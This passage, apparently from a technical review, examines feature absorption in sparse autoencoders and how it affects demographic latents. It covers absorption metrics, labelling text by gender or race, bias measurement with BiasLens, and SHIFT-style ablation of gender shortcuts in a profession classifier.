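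They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as one would expect if the sparsity pressure in the proof also operates in real training. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

They consider these rates underestimates. A token counts only if one latent dominates and the main latents do not activate at all, so the metric excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The metric also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) has copied the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Ablating a latent at the word therefore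 has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not that latent has absorbed the first-letter feature.

### Scores without ablation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, replace ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. For each token, they add up what the main latents contribute along the probe direction (M) and what the absorbing latents contribute (A). If the main latents supply less of the direction than the model's activation contains, the score for that token is

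absorption score = A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. They average the scores over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The score counts partial absorption. In the unit-length version of the earlier proof, the "female" latent contributes 1 − δ on "mother" and the "mother" latent contributes δ, so the score is δ. For the toy SAE, where δ ≈ 0.78, the score is about 0.78 on a clear mention of a mother. The ablation metric would give zero for the same mention because the "female" latent still fires weakly.

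The score shows that the SAE's reconstruction contains the parent's direction, but not that the model uses it. It also depends on which latents can count as absorbing. The settings listed in *SAEBench* require no minimum alignment with the probe and don't limit the number of latents, so hundreds of tiny overlaps could add up to a high score.

On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues also found less absorption at higher L0. Absorption increased with SAE width in every design they tested, though only slightly in one. The patterns were substantially different on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that they suspect represents spelling, professions and demographics less robustly. A weak result on a small model might therefore be due to the model rather than the SAE.

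*A Geometric View* describes a measurement that also does without the probe. It treats letters as parents and two-letter prefixes as children, so "st" is a child of "s", and it needs only the labels and the latents' activations. The paper reports absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens at one sparsity level. At an L0 of 640, the problem is instead that the first latent chosen for a letter fires on at least half the tokens of 8.9 letters on average. Measurement is easier without a probe, but a probe excludes tokens on which the model itself doesn't represent the concept. Excluding them matters little for spelling, which the model knows well, but much more for something like the gender of an ambiguous first name.

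The reliability of these absorption scores is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in *SAEBench* and found serious problems in two, but it excluded absorption because that measure diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality.

### From letters to concept families

*Tree SAE* also uses the first-letter task and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extend the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family is a parent, and its 4 to 16 members are the children.

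None of the families is demographic. Countries and languages come closest because they correlate with ethnicity, but the test covers names such as "France" rather than descriptions of people. The families are still more like gender than spelling is, because "Monday" implies "weekday" by its meaning, just as "mother" implies "female".

Dalili and Mahdavi take natural occurrences of the words from a large text collection and train a probe to separate each family from other tokens. They select main latents with the same 0.03 rule and report two figures:

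- **Mean absorption** is the average share of the concept's direction that absorbing latents supply. Up to three latents can count, each needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the direction in the model's activation.
- **Full absorption** is the share of cases in which all main latents are silent and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the direction. Its cosine similarity needs to be only 0.025.

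The table gives results for two common SAE designs with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | L0 | Letters, mean | Letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 60 | 11.6% | 22.0% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| Top-K | 120 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| Top-K | 240 | 23.1% | 17.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
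| BatchTopK | 60 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 48.8% | 30.0% |
| BatchTopK | 120 | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| BatchTopK | 240 | 32.4% | 28.1% | 65.9% | 27.2% |

Full absorption can exceed mean absorption because its cosine similarity threshold is lower. Many of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.10, so they would count towards full absorption but not mean absorption.

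Absorption clearly occurs outside spelling too. Mean absorption is at least twice as high for families as for letters in every row, while full absorption is usually only somewhat higher. This suggests that with meaningful categories the main latents often still fire but share the concept's direction with others. The two measures would matter for different uses of demographic latents. Someone counting mentions of women misses a case only if the latent doesn't fire or its activation falls below a threshold, whereas someone ablating the latent leaves behind whatever part of the direction the other latents carry.

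These figures are rough, though. Top-K's mean of 52.7% has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three random seeds. Mean absorption also rises with L0 here, which conflicts with the Gemma-2-2B results. Full absorption on letters mostly falls with L0 for Top-K but rises for BatchTopK. Width has no consistent effect either. Between 12,288 and 49,152 latents, full absorption on letters rose from 17.0% to 25.5% for Top-K at an L0 of 60, but fell from 28.8% to 16.7% for BatchTopK at an L0 of 120. The studies differ in model, SAE design and scoring, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results on L0. Researchers therefore can't rely on the spelling results to choose a width or L0 that would protect a gender latent from absorption.

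No published study appears to have measured absorption directly for gender, race or age. One test in *SAEBench* includes the gender of Nobel laureates, but it measures how well an SAE separates gender from other attributes, not whether a gender latent fires on every woman. The test transfers latent values from one laureate's name to another's and checks whether the model changes its answer about gender but not about field or country of birth.

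Dalili and Mahdavi study how Mistral-7B, a larger language model, represents age, but they don't study absorption. The model's activations for different ages lie along a curve, and moving an activation along the curve makes "senior" more likely than "child". If the model represents age as a curve and not a single direction, one linear probe for "old" would be a poor standard for judging latents. Separate probes for children, young adults and elderly people might work better.

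### How to test a "female" latent

The spelling procedure carries over to gender with some changes. This version is a proposal and nobody appears to have run it.

| Step | First letter | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | Alphabetic tokens from the model's vocabulary | Words and names for women, words and names for men, and neutral words |
| Linear probe | One for each letter | Mentions of women against all other cases |
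| Main latents | Add latents while F1 rises by more than 0.03 | The same rule |
| Missed cases | The probe is right and all main latents are silent | The same rule |
| Causal measure | Correct letter's logit minus the mean of the others | "She" logit minus "he" logit |

The examples without women should include both men and objects. A probe trained to distinguish women only from men may learn the difference between the two rather than what is present when the text mentions a woman, and one trained to distinguish women only from objects may learn to detect people. No word should appear in both the training set and the test set, so that the probe cannot succeed on "mother" by memorising it.

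The 0.03 rule needs care because its result depends on how common each word is in the test set. Take the earlier example of 1,000 mentions of women, in which the "female" latent fires on 600, and other latents cover 200 first names, 150 mothers and 50 actresses. Assume that every latent has perfect precision:

| Latents included | Recall | F1 | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female" | 0.60 | 0.750 | |
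| + first names | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| + "mother" | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.085 |
| + "actress" | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.026 |

The first-name and "mother" latents both pass the threshold, so the rule classifies them as splits. Only the 50 actresses remain as possible absorption, so the measured absorption rate is at most 5%, even though the "female" latent misses 40% of the mentions. This problem rarely arises in the spelling task, because variants of "short" make up a tiny share of the vocabulary. For gender, it would help to include many different words and weight them equally. Researchers should also report the recall of the "female" latent alone, because that is the latent people use.

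Random variation could also affect the selection. Chanin ran the single-latent probing test in *SAEBench* with five seeds on the same SAE and estimated that two accuracy scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. That figure comes from other tasks and measures accuracy instead of F1, but it is large enough relative to a threshold of 0.03 to justify repeating the selection with several seeds.

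For the causal measure, the prompt should lead the model to choose a pronoun. After "The widow closed the door because", for instance, one can compute

m = logit("she") − logit("he")

and ablate each active latent at the token "widow". If the "female" latent is silent and ablating the "widow" latent sharply lowers m, the "widow" latent may have absorbed the "female" direction. As with "short", the next step is to remove the probe direction from that latent and repeat the ablation. If most of the effect disappears, the case for absorption is strong. If it remains, the model is probably using some other information about widows to predict "she".

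The spelling thresholds should not carry over unchanged. A lead of 1.0 suited a measure that compares one letter with the average of 25 others, but the gap between two pronouns may have a different scale. The layer limit will probably differ too. Researchers would have to find the layer at which the model moves gender information away from the noun, then use ablation before that layer and a projection score after it.

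### Why gender is harder than spelling

A word's first letter is a property of that word alone, whereas a passage often indicates a person's gender many times. In a biography that mentions "Maria", "her" and "actress", ablating a latent at one of these tokens may have little effect because the others still indicate the gender. Short sentences with a single mention avoid this problem, but they are much less like the biographies and medical notes used in bias research. A tokeniser may also split a less common name into several tokens, and the gender may become clear only at the last one.

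The labels are also open to dispute. If a name list marks "Robin" as female, a latent can be counted as wrong for not activating on the name, even when that is reasonable. Such mistakes affect the measurement twice, because the same labels train the probe and determine which cases count as missed. A stricter test could use only words whose meaning specifies gender, such as "widow" and "queen", but it would leave out first names, which much of the research on demographic bias depends on.

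Occupations need separate treatment because a model may associate them with a gender that the text doesn't state. For example, if the model predicts "she" after "the nurse", a probe may find the "female" direction there. A "female" latent that doesn't activate on "nurse" misses this association but is correct about the text. Researchers studying stereotypes would count this as a miss, but those counting women in a dataset would not.

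Race lacks even a convenient causal measure, because English pronouns do not mark it. The available labels may also apply to the wrong unit of text. Ahsan and Wallace had one self-reported race for each patient, and few of the patients' notes mentioned race. When their "Black latent" does not activate on a particular word, the patient's label alone is not enough to determine whether it should have.

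## Labelling text with demographic latents

An SAE gives each latent one activation per token, but a researcher counting biographies of women or comments about race needs one label per text. To get that label, the researcher chooses a latent, combines its activations across the tokens, and sets a threshold the result must reach for the text to count as positive.

### From activations to labels

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs documents through Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents. Each latent's highest activation on any token in a document (max pooling) is converted to a yes or no. A language model names each latent after reading ten random phrases on which the latent fires and ten on which it doesn't. Llama doesn't need to have written the documents, so a single SAE can label chatbot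 answers, film descriptions or website comments.

With max pooling, a latent only has to fire on one mention of a woman for the text to be detected. If it fires on each mention with probability 0.6, independently, it detects 60% of texts with one mention, 84% of those with two and 94% of those with three. Absorption breaks this independence because the latent fails to fire on the same words every time. It will probably still detect a biography that contains "she", but it may miss a note that contains "mother" five times and no pronouns.

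False firings also accumulate as texts get longer. A latent that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand mislabels about 2% of texts with 20 tokens and 39% of texts with 500, again assuming independence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tests latents across languages, scripts and wordings, reports a similar problem. Its max-pooled scores were near 1.0 and its mean-pooled scores were erratic across layers, so the study used only the last token.

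Mean pooling averages a latent's activations over the text. A single "she" with an activation of 1 gives a mean of 0.1 in a ten-token sentence and 0.005 in a 200-token paragraph, so the same threshold can label the sentence but miss the paragraph. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that the mean also can't distinguish steady moderate activation from an occasional large spike.

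There is no standard threshold for counting a latent as active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores the precision and recall of latents against known synthetic features, counts any activation above zero. Another study, described below, requires an activation above 5.0. The choice of threshold matters most under partial absorption.

| Fault | Where it enters | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
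| Splitting | Choosing the latent | One of several "female" latents covers only its own share of the cases |
| Absorption | The activation itself | The value is zero, so no threshold recovers the case |
| Partial absorption | Pooling and threshold | A value of 0.22 passes a threshold of zero but fails one of 0.5, and a mean dilutes it further |

The usual ways of choosing a latent do little to reveal feature splitting or absorption. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language model reads latent descriptions and selects those that could reveal a user's gender. It is instructed to keep only strong and explicit indicators, which favours precision. The model can select several parts of a split concept, such as pronouns and first names, but it would reject a "nurse" latent that had absorbed part of "female".

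Tests of the descriptions can also miss cases where a latent should activate but doesn't. One common test asks a judge to pick out the intruder among several examples of a latent's activity. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, notes that this task doesn't check whether the latent is silent on other examples that fit its description. Tian and colleagues found that their recall measure correlates only weakly with other common latent scores, so researchers can't use those scores to find latents with good recall.

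Testing the latent on single words can also mislead. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combined pairs of synthetic features and found that some latents fire on a feature alone but not on the combination. Precision stayed near one while recall dropped. The effect was mild, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.0, but a latent that fires on "woman" in a word list may still miss some mentions of women in full sentences.

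### How missed cases distort a comparison

Let π be the true share of texts about women in some group of texts. The latent has recall r and a false-positive rate f, the share of the other texts on which it fires. It labels πr of all the texts correctly and (1 − π)f of them wrongly, so the measured share is

m = πr + (1 − π)f

If two groups A and B have the same r and f, the difference between their measured shares is

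m_A − m_B = (π_A − π_B)(r − f)

Low recall then shrinks the gap but can't reverse it, provided r is larger than f. People who say a noisy label is good enough for comparisons have this case in mind. When recall differs between the groups, the gap can widen or reverse.

In an invented example, women are 90% of nurses and 40% of professors. The latent never fires on men, but it fires on 60% of female nurses and 95% of female professors.

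| | Nurses | Professors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.95 | |
| Measured share | 54% | 38% | 16 points |

With no false positives, one can split the measured gap into two parts, writing r̄ and π̄ for the averages of the two groups:

m_A − m_B = r̄(π_A − π_B) + π̄(r_A − r_B)

0.16 = 0.775 × 0.50 + 0.65 × (−0.35)

Low average recall accounts for about 11 of the 34 missing points, and unequal recall for about 23. If recall among the nurses fell below 0.42, women would appear to make up a larger share of the professors than of the nurses.

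Absorption could plausibly produce this pattern. In the extended proof, the latent for an occupation absorbs more of the "female" direction when the occupation's gender ratio is more skewed, so recall could be lowest where women are most common. Pronouns would hide much of the effect in full biographies, but headlines, job titles and short comments contain fewer such cues. No published study appears to have measured the recall of a "female" latent by occupation, so the size of the distortion in practice is unknown.

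### Correcting the shares with hand labels

Solving the formula for π gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

Hand-labelling a random sample of texts gives estimates of r and f, which are then used to correct the measured share. In the example, the corrected shares are 0.54/0.60 = 90% for the nurses and 0.38/0.95 = 40% for the professors.

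This works only with a separate sample for each group. With equal numbers of nurses and professors, the latent's overall recall is 92/130, or about 0.71. Applying that figure to both groups gives estimates of 76% and 54% women. The total number of women is correct, but the estimated gap between the groups is 23 points instead of 50.

The samples must also be large enough to estimate recall precisely. Among 100 hand-labelled nurses, about 90 are women, and the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.70. The corrected share of women is 77% if recall is 0.70, but an impossible 108% if recall is 0.50.

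A steadier method keeps the sample's own labels in view. It takes the share of women among the texts on which the latent fires, does the same for the texts on which it is silent, and weights the two by how common each kind of text is in the full collection:

π = m × P(woman | fires) + (1 − m) × P(woman | silent)

For samples of 100 texts per group from a very large collection, the approximate 95% margins are as follows.

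| Method | Nurses | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±5.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| Hand labels and latent | ±5.5 points | ±2.7 points |

The latent makes the estimate for professors much more precise. It barely improves the estimate for nurses, because more than three-quarters of the nurses it leaves unlabelled are women. When recall is poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand labels.

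Neither method works with a badly chosen sample. Checking only texts on which the latent fired reveals false positives but not misses. Results from one source of text may also not hold for another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On texts translated into French, its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Hand-labelling only English texts would not have revealed this failure.

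Correcting for the texts a latent misses takes a large sample when the group is rare. If 2% of the texts are about a group, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, which is far too few to estimate recall. Correcting the group's overall share also doesn't identify which texts the latent missed, so comparisons of the labelled texts by topic or tone still use a skewed selection.

### Wrong names and stereotypes

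Two faults other than absorption can spoil a demographic label, and they call for different repairs.

A latent may detect a concept well but have the wrong description, in which case it needs a better one. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places and concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it, and anyone using it to count scientists would have counted references to Italy instead.

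A latent may instead fire on cues that are only associated with a group. The top examples for Ahsan and Wallace's "Black latent" included cocaine use and incarceration. Such firing raises f unevenly. Suppose a "female" latent fires on every text about a woman, half of the texts about male nurses and none of the texts about male professors. The measured shares are then 95% and 40%, a gap of 55 points. In this example the stereotype exaggerates the difference between the occupations, whereas absorption hid most of it. If the latent had both faults, the gap would be 21 points, and a reader could not tell from that number alone that one error had widened the gap while the other had narrowed it.

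Comparing the latent's activation on the word "nurse" in "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" helps to separate the cases. Activation in both sentences suggests a stereotype. No activation in either is compatible with absorption, but the latent may simply respond to explicit words such as "she", and the probe and ablation tests described earlier are needed to tell which.

How a researcher turns the latent into a label can make the errors worse. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks is to decide whether a historical figure is male. The best single latent for this task is described as "references to female individuals", so a classifier has to predict "male" when the latent is inactive. It then labels every woman the latent misses as a man. In the invented example, such a label would classify 46% of the nurses as men, when the true figure is 10%.

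### What studies of gender latents have measured

The most detailed map of gender latents comes from a very small model. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës. They then trained one SAE per layer, each with 2,688 to 4,480 latents, at most 50 of them active at a time.

To link latents to concepts, they wrote 665 short prompts and marked each for eleven concepts, including female, male, family, marriage and wealth. A prompt can have several marks: "His wife" counts as female, male and marriage. They kept a latent if its activation exceeded 5.0 on at least 5 and at most 150 prompts. For each remaining latent and concept they calculated

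ΔP = P(fires | concept present) − P(fires | concept absent)

and discarded pairs for which this was zero or negative. They ranked the rest by average precision, which is high when the prompts with the concept get the highest activations, and assigned each latent to its best concept.

Across all layers, 121 latents had "female" as their main concept and 74 had "male". These counts alone do not establish feature splitting, because they combine eight separate SAEs, each of which may have its own latents for gender. The mean average precision was about 0.30 for "female" and 0.31 for "male". A few latents did much better, up to 0.74 for one "male" latent. Of the seven best detectors that Mahran and Simbeck list, six are for "male", one is for "family", and none is for "female".

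They computed recall, since P(fires | concept present) is recall at a threshold of 5.0, but they report only average precision and a measure of how far a latent's main concept leads its second one. Average precision falls both when a latent misses true cases and when it ranks false ones highly, so we can't tell from a value of 0.30 which problem is larger. The selection rule also admits latents with very low recall, because a latent needs only five prompts to qualify.

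They report that "female" seldom has its own latent and usually shares one with marriage, family or another theme, and they speculate that the novels' female viewpoint may be the reason. Absorption is another possible explanation. If latents for wives and mothers had absorbed the "female" direction, "female" would appear mainly alongside such themes. The marks could also produce the pattern, because every prompt containing "wife" is marked as both female and marriage. One could test this by listing P(fires | female) separately for "girl", "wife", "mother" and "she".

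Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, avoid choosing a gender latent at all. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a model ties a concept such as "doctor" more closely to "male" or to "female". For each of the three concepts, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes sentences containing the concept, and a linear classifier at each layer learns to separate them from random web text.
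2. The method feeds the model a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", and pushes its activations along the classifier's direction until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. An SAE encodes the last layer's activations before and after the push. The difference between the two lists of latent activations, after normalisation, is the concept's vector C.

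The bias score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

score = |cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female)|

Gao and colleagues compare the scores with six established measures of bias. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the items in the same order.

| Established measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
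| Equal opportunity | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Sentence similarity (SEAT) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract claims a correlation above 0.85, but this holds for only four of the 18 entries. The first four rows concern whether reviews that mention topics such as food or service lean positive or negative, and each correlation is based on six topics. Only the last two rows involve gender and occupations, and their agreement ranges from good to negligible. For equal opportunity, the paper's text gives 0.43 and 0.60 on the two Gemma models, which conflicts with its table.

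BiasLens does not measure the precision or recall of a gender latent. It compares whole lists of latents, so splitting distorts its results less than it distorts a label based on one latent. Absorption could still cause it to miss an association. Suppose the model represents "nurse" as a direction for the occupation plus an equally strong "female" direction. If the SAE keeps the two apart, "nurse" activates both latents and has a cosine of about 0.71 with "female". If the "nurse" latent has absorbed the "female" direction, "nurse" activates only that latent and the cosine is zero. The latent's decoder column still contains the association, but BiasLens uses only the encoder. This prediction follows from the method's design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

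Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset for pairs of latents that fire on the same texts more often than chance would predict, even though their descriptions have little in common. They found that latents for offensive language often fired together with latents for race, gender and religion. A language model then relabelled a subset of the comments for each concept, and the correlations mostly held up. Of the work described here, this is the closest to the correction from a labelled sample, but they used the new labels to check correlations and did not report precision or recall for the gender or race latents.

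### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Labelling text by gender starts from a known concept, so a latent may not be the right tool for it. By their argument, an SAE is better suited to finding out what the comments that people find offensive have in common, because the concept isn't specified in advance and the SAE supplies thousands of candidate answers.

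They cite large evaluations in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting named concepts. They argue that this is expected because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the activations has more information to use. An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery, because once researchers have used it to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. The new labels would also show if the latent had fired on only some of the relevant texts. Detection has no such later step, so each miss is an error in the result.

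*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses SAEs to find topics and separate annotations to label gender and ethnicity. It trains the SAEs on about 200 million automatically written captions of people and looks for topics associated with particular combinations of gender and ethnicity. Poverty and hunger, for example, are among the topics most associated with Black women. Because the gender and ethnicity labels don't come from SAE latents, a "female" latent with poor recall can't distort them.

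The best argument for using latents as labels is that one pass through an SAE labels a document for tens of thousands of properties, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The labels can also be reused for later questions. Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the texts in batches found them only for some orderings of the texts. In a separate task, describing how sets of documents differ, the language model baselines cost two to eight times as much as their method. Jiang and colleagues also name feature absorption as a weakness of their approach.

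This is a good reply for exploration, which is how Peng and colleagues classify that work. It is weaker when someone has a single question about gender, because labelling for one attribute does not use the other 65,535 latents, and checking against hand labels in every group reduces the saving.

Both groups guard against errors by relabelling the data after a latent has suggested a correlation. This exposes false correlations, but a real one that absorption has weakened may never be selected for relabelling. In the example of nurses and professors, a search that reported only differences of 20 points or more would have missed a true difference of 50 points.

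## Removing gender from a classifier

A classifier trained to recognise professions may learn to use gender as a shortcut, because women outnumber men in some professions and men outnumber women in others. Researchers have tried to remove this shortcut by ablating an SAE's gender latents, but absorption may leave part of the shortcut in place.

### What ablation leaves behind

We can use the two-feature proof to calculate what remains after an ablation. On the word "mother", the "female" latent adds (1 − δ)f₁ and the "mother" latent adds f₂ + δf₁, where f₁ is the "female" direction, f₂ is what is specific to mothers, and δ is the degree of absorption. Zeroing the "female" latent therefore leaves f₂ + δf₁, and zeroing the "mother" latent leaves (1 − δ)f₁. The table shows what remains with no absorption, with the partial absorption in the earlier toy SAE (δ ≈ 0.78), and with full absorption.

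| Latent set to zero | "Woman" | "Mother", δ = 0 | "Mother", δ = 0.78 | "Mother", δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₁ | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| "Female" | 0 | f₂ | 0.78f₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| "Mother" | f₁ | f₁ | 0.22f₁ | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without absorption, zeroing the "female" latent removes gender as intended and leaves f₂, which one could read as parenthood without a gender. With full absorption, it removes gender from "woman" but has no effect on "mother". Zeroing the "mother" latent too removes the remaining gender, but it also destroys the information about motherhood. When δ is above zero, the researcher cannot remove all of f₁ and keep f₂ just by zeroing latents. They would have to remove the f₁ component from the "mother" latent's decoder column.

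Incomplete ablation can also affect people unequally. Suppose a hiring classifier subtracts one point from an applicant's score for each unit of f₁. After the ablation, it no longer penalises an applicant described as a woman, but it still subtracts δ points from one described as a mother. A check using only general words such as "woman" and "she" would find no bias.

### SHIFT on nurses and professors

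In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested ablation on a classifier they had deliberately biased. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short web biographies labeled by profession and gender. The gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography (*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*). The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

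Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses.
2. Estimate how much zeroing each SAE latent would change the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
3. Have a person look at the text on which each of these latents fires and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
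4. Zero the irrelevant latents. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

None of this requires a balanced dataset or knowing in advance that gender is the problem. The table gives accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced test set, both overall and for the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
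|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data. On Gemma-2-2B, the ablation alone was much less successful because it also damaged information the classifier needed to recognise professions. Retraining repaired this damage without bringing the bias back.

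On Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues kept 67 latents in the second step and ablated 55 of them. On Gemma-2-2B, they ablated 43 of 46. The 55 latents come from 16 SAEs attached to different parts of the model, an average of three or four per SAE, so the count doesn't mean that gender split into 55 pieces. A gender signal that passes through several layers can appear in the SAE at each of them.

They also report how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. On Pythia-70M, this fell from 87.4% to 52.0% after SHIFT and retraining, close to the 50% expected from chance. But it fell largely because profession accuracy rose. For half of the test set (male nurses and female professors), an answer can match the profession or the gender but not both. The two accuracies therefore cannot add up to more than 150%, so a classifier that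 is 93.1% accurate on profession can match gender at most 56.9% of the time.

These figures show that the classifier stopped relying on gender, which was the aim, but not that gender had disappeared from the activations. Measuring how much remained would require training a new probe to predict gender from the ablated activations. The retraining result gives some indirect evidence. In the biased training data, gender predicts the label as well as profession does, yet the retrained classifier relied on profession, so the ablation must have made gender considerably harder to use.

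### Deleting the words instead

A 2025 re-analysis cast doubt on whether Bias in Bios is hard enough to test SHIFT. On Pythia-70M, 10 of the 55 ablated latents belong to the SAE on the model's embeddings. The model looks up each token's embedding vector without using the surrounding text, so these latents can respond only to individual tokens such as "she" or "his". Ablating just those 10 works nearly as well as ablating all 55.

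| Change | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Ablate all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The last row shows a new classifier trained on the biased set after pronouns and gendered honorifics were deleted from the biographies, with no SAE involved. The fairest comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which reached 93.1% overall and 89.0% for the worst group, so the two methods are practically tied.

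The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because its result comes from a classifier on layer 1, while SHIFT used one on layer 4. With the gendered words deleted, a layer 4 classifier reached only 86.5%. By layer 4, the model may represent gender using first names, which weren't on the deletion list, and other remaining cues, but the re-analysis doesn't test this. A researcher without balanced data would have no easy way to know that layer 1 was the better choice. Still, deleting words is so simple that SHIFT's success on this dataset provides little evidence about whether SAEs are needed.

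In his reply, Marks agrees with the main criticism and separates two questions that the experiment could answer. The first is whether SHIFT works as intended. The ablations could have left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to learn the same shortcut, but they did not. The second is whether SHIFT is better than simpler methods, and on this task it isn't.

Marks considers it shaky to argue that SHIFT would succeed on harder tasks where word deletion would fail, because SHIFT may have worked here only by doing the equivalent of deleting gendered words. If so, the two methods would fail on the same tasks. The results for the 45 later latents and for Gemma-2-2B, whose SAEs do not cover the embeddings, are in his view very weak evidence that SHIFT is more general. He also points out that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, whereas people can delete the words behind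 a shortcut only if they already know about it.

The re-analysis also limits what we can learn about absorption from SHIFT. The classifier averages the model's activations over the tokens in a biography, and biographies contain many pronouns. Suppose eight tokens in a biography indicate that its subject is a woman, six pronouns plus "mother" and "Maria", and each contributes equally to the average. If latents for "mother" and "Maria" have completely absorbed the "female" direction, zeroing a "female" latent that fires on the pronouns removes three-quarters of the gender signal. That might well be enough to make profession a more useful signal than gender for the classifier. SHIFT could therefore succeed on Bias in Bios even if absorption were common among relationship words and names.

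### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They tried two ways to replace the person who judges the latents. In one, a language model reads each latent's examples and rates how strongly the latent relates to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, and less for gender (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) than for profession (0.58).

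The other way needs no judge. A linear probe learns to predict gender, and each latent gets an attribution score:

attribution = (d · P) × (mean activation on women − mean activation on men)

Here d is the latent's decoder column and P is the probe's direction. A latent scores high if it adds a lot of the gender direction and fires more for one gender than the other. The test zeroes the N latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, and calculates

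SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

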